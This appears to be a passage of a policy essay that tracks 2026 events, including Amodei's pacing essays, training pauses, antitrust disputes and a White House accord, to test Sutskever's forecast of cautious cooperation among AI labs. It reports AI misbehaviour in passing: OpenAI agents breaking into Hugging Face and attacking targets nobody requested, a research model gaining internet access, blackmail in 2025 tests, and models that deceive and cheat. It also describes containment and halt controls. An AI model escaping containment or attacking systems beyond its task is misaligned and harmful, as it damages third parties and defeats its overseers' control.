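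The dispute gives some support to Sutskever's prediction of collaboration, but mostly through the actions of staff. Kalinowski gave up a job, and others publicly backed a competitor against their own employers' potential customer. Altman's statement made it harder for the Pentagon to isolate Anthropic, but only for about a day. The evidence would have been stronger if OpenAI had refused classified work until the government withdrew its threats against Anthropic. In March, Fortune asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could realistically expect when the leaders of the two labs got on so badly.

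The dispute also complicates Sutskever's prediction about governments. The US government did want to do something about powerful AI, but it wanted fewer restrictions on its own use. As for his prediction that labs would converge, OpenAI and Anthropic stated the same two red lines, but Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The dispute was also about permitted uses, whereas Sutskever was mainly predicting agreement on how to align superintelligence.

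### Security work and the summer's alarms

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a more practical kind of cooperation. It gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix security flaws in important software. Google and Microsoft were launch partners, but OpenAI was not. Sharing an unreleased model with a competitor is much stronger evidence of collaboration than the joint evaluation was. However, Google is also a major investor in Anthropic, and the project was meant to secure software, not align AI.

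In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Sutskever's argument relies on events like this. Unlike the blackmail attempts in the 2025 tests, it affected a real company, so neither OpenAI nor its rivals could treat the danger as purely hypothetical.

Also in July, 1,134 AI lab employees signed a statement about the pressure on each lab not to slow down alone. This supports Sutskever's idea that the people building AI will become worried as it gets stronger. But worry alone does not remove the pressure they described, which is the assurance problem.

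Relations between the companies were mixed that month. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) presents the two labs as allies with similar proposals for federal regulation. Researchers value open models because anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, so their shared wariness of open ones also suits them commercially and is weak evidence of cooperation on safety. Amodei said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, but he did not sign an industry letter about them, according to The Next Web.

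A week later, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as isolated from the rest of the industry, partly because of its caution. Yet Anthropic had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI, and its models led most independent benchmarks. Its reputation for caution had evidently not ruined its business, so the fear of falling behind seems a little less compelling. It is hard to know how much more Anthropic would have lost by actually pausing.

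Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also set up an alliance on open AI security that summer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the labs whose cooperation matters most, did not join at its launch. Their absence counts only slightly against the forecast, because companies can have good reasons to stay out of a group that a supplier organises.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This is the best evidence for the prediction of paranoia in the nine months after Sutskever's interview, because OpenAI gave up training time while its competitors could carry on. The pause came about a month after the Hugging Face break-in, which fits his account of labs changing course when they see what AI can do, although the timing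 doesn't prove that one caused the other. It was short and partial, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for long enough to lose its position.

### Sutskever's own company

SSI has done little in public to bring about the cooperation Sutskever predicts. It took investment from Nvidia and planned to expand its computing power, as any lab trying to reach superintelligence would. It does not appear to have published a safety framework or joined the Frontier Model Forum. Sutskever's endorsement of the paper on written reasoning was personal and did not commit SSI to anything.

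Competitors who wanted assurance that SSI was being careful would have had almost nothing to check. SSI had no product on the market, so it arguably had less to disclose than OpenAI or Anthropic. But a model can be dangerous before its release, which is why Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's decision to report on models it uses only internally. This risk matters especially for SSI, given its original "straight shot" plan.

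## September to December 2026: rival chief executives call for a slowdown

### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all AI companies, including his own, must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Training could continue, but he wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

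Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He said that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and that every lab should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

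This is close to what Sutskever had predicted, since a lab's leader saw what AI could do and changed his mind. But Amodei also had a reason that Sutskever did not mention. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

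His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the AI testing group METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps assess how the lab trains its models, as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did, and called on governments to require it of the others.
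2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most for the assurance problem, because a team inside each lab could find out whether it is being careful.

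Amodei thought some of the coordination in the second step would need legal help. He asked the US government to mediate talks between labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The waiver would be an assurance that the government won't prosecute competitors under antitrust law for coordinating on a named subject.

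He also argued that democracies could slow down only so far by themselves. If American companies gave up more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called the same day for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. She also wanted a law letting the government block unsafe models, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The chip ban fits his argument, because a longer lead would give American labs more time to slow down.

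### What the rivals agreed to

Three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman endorsed it at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details needed working through. Berkowitz did not report a reaction from Sutskever.

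Of the three, only Altman promised any action. He agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to the text of his post in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*. Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly, since his company, SpaceXAI, sells Anthropic a lot of data-centre capacity. Hassabis endorsed a general direction, and none of the three said how much slower development should be.

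Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* the day before the essay appeared. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

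The labs were therefore in contact as well as in public agreement, but this does not appear to have produced a mutual commitment by early December. The companies had announced no shared terms for slowing down, no way of checking each other and no penalty for a lab that did not comply. At the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing separate proposals for what an agreement or a law might contain.

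### The antitrust suit and the waiver

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to improve products more slowly could look like one. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on those grounds. They argued that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and asked for triple damages and a court order.

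The plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. As Stan explained, they treated Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake or object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the four companies agreed to something. Anyone who wants to count 12 September as the collaboration Sutskever forecast has to show much the same thing. The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, because nobody named a pace, a date or a model to delay. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is probably stronger evidence.

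Altman said that work on safety could start without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. He is right about a lot of safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members share information about vulnerabilities. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests.

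But Altman's answer doesn't cover the hardest case, a mutual commitment to hold back, which is the kind of agreement most likely to get labs sued.

The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration also called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The suspicion is easier to understand given that this was considerably more than the narrow waiver Amodei had asked for in public.

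Others were divided over an antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried to put one into the annual defence bill. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse, but still proposed a way to structure safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks about safety methods, but it would be less reassuring to labs that wanted to agree on a delay, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

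### Sacks's challenge and the Chinese labs

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the essay by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture here means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

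There are grounds for this suspicion. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that everyone observes preserves the leader's position. The reply, as in the two-lab example, is that a lab that holds back alone can end up worst off. That explains why a lab would refuse a long pause, but it is a weak reason to refuse a short one, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later slowed down a little on their own.

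Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had opposed slowing down two days before the essay, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to the industry, which might buy fewer of them if it slowed down.

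This objection is serious because Amodei wanted an extra year or two but would not let American labs slow down by more than their lead. If the lead is only a few months, his second step can't provide the time he wants without the third. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, went further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. They would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

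It is unclear what terms China would accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States would have to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal. The chip controls Amodei supports could therefore make an agreement harder to reach by extending the American lead.

### OpenAI stops training again

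OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was the strongest evidence yet for Sutskever's prediction that labs would become paranoid. It was a few days shorter than the August pause but broader, since the earlier one had covered only some reinforcement learning.

During the pause, OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said such documents should ideally become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

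On 18 November, OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

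OpenAI's review of a model before staff can use it is especially good evidence, because it slows the company down at a stage that customers and regulators don't see. AI now helps to build its successors, so a lab loses some speed when it keeps a new model from its own researchers.

These events should be discounted somewhat as evidence for Sutskever's forecast, because OpenAI may have had motives other than caution. It acted after its containment had failed, so it may have been fixing an embarrassing fault under pressure from Congress and the press. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September to preserve capacity. A training pause may free up capacity for customers, so pausing may have been easier for OpenAI than at another time.

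OpenAI also kept releasing models. In August it warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the unreleased Astra might meet its threshold for critical cybersecurity capability. It had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

### Whether other labs followed

Sutskever's prediction covered all AI companies, but Anthropic is the only other lab that seems to have made a comparable change. By the end of November it had started working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. The law would also regulate how fast capabilities advance and set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

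Anthropic immediately adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Amodei wants the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks.

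The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability once self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's rule would then add 84 days. Even a 90-day wait per generation would add only about a year and a half, roughly the time Amodei said he wanted.

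The six-week delay is better evidence of caution than the waiting period, because Anthropic put off work it could have started in November. The delay is also a change from Anthropic's position in February, when it said it could not commit to stronger measures unless its competitors did the same. But Anthropic called the waiting period an experiment and had introduced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

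Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, two of the four labs whose leaders agreed on 12 September, do not appear to have announced a pause or waiting period of their own by early December, although Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the essay.

### Shared limits on capability

In November, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, proposed a different kind of restraint in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for labs to agree on limits to how capable their AI may become, and suggested perplexity as a way to measure that capability.

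Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next piece. If the passage has *N* pieces and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th piece that really came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. One that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity for every lab's models.

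Perplexity is attractive because it takes little compute to measure and tends to improve smoothly as labs train larger models on more text. It could therefore provide warning before a model reaches the limit, which Anthropic's blurred danger thresholds did not. Labs would have to use the same test passages and allow for differences in how their models divide up text, but both problems are solvable.

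A perplexity limit seems less likely to contain the dangers that alarmed the labs in 2026. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would also apply to one model at a time, whereas the Hugging Face attackers were a swarm. Language models already predict text better than people do, so human performance doesn't show where to set a limit "relative to people".

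Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it. Labs can therefore all support a limit in principle while each assumes it will be beyond its own next model, and a lab could keep a stronger model in-house and report the score of a weaker one. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check for this if rival labs accepted the same evaluators and let them compare results.

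OpenAI's proposals are more concrete than the cap Sutskever wished for, because they suggest something to measure. But he wanted to cap *power*, which depends on what a system can access and control as well as how intelligent it is.

The proposals are modest evidence that the labs' strategies are converging. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now say that competition alone should not determine how fast AI develops. But on 30 November one company proposed a limit on how capable AI becomes and the other a limit on how fast it improves itself, and neither adopted the other's plan. Sutskever mainly expected the labs' strategies to converge on alignment, which neither plan is about.

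### Governments and the public

President Trump at first dismissed the alarm, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. But seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary, and it advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators.

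The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Sutskever's company, SSI, is not among the six. This is the closest that rival companies came to a mutual commitment in 2026, since several accepted the same duties, deadlines and outside checks. But it concerns how carefully they work and does not require any of them to slow down.

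In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. Terry noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's milder proposals were also received coolly. Even people who want regulation were wary of Anthropic's version. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that a leaked draft of the company's preferred bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

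The public mostly agreed with the case for slowing down. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). This supports Sutskever's second prediction, though many people dislike AI because of jobs or electricity use. The surge of concern in Congress in September is better evidence, because it followed the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

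### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

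The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of support for a slowdown. The accusation that Anthropic is racing is harder to dismiss, because its waiting period restricts self-improvement for only two weeks per model.

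Amodei gave Anthropic's side of the argument in his second essay, twelve days later. He admitted that being the leading company speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic had made many mistakes. But he argued that a leader can also pull its rivals towards safer practices, because they copy whatever wins over recruits and customers. His best recent example is Altman, who promised, two and a half hours after the first essay appeared, to match the embedded evaluators. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.
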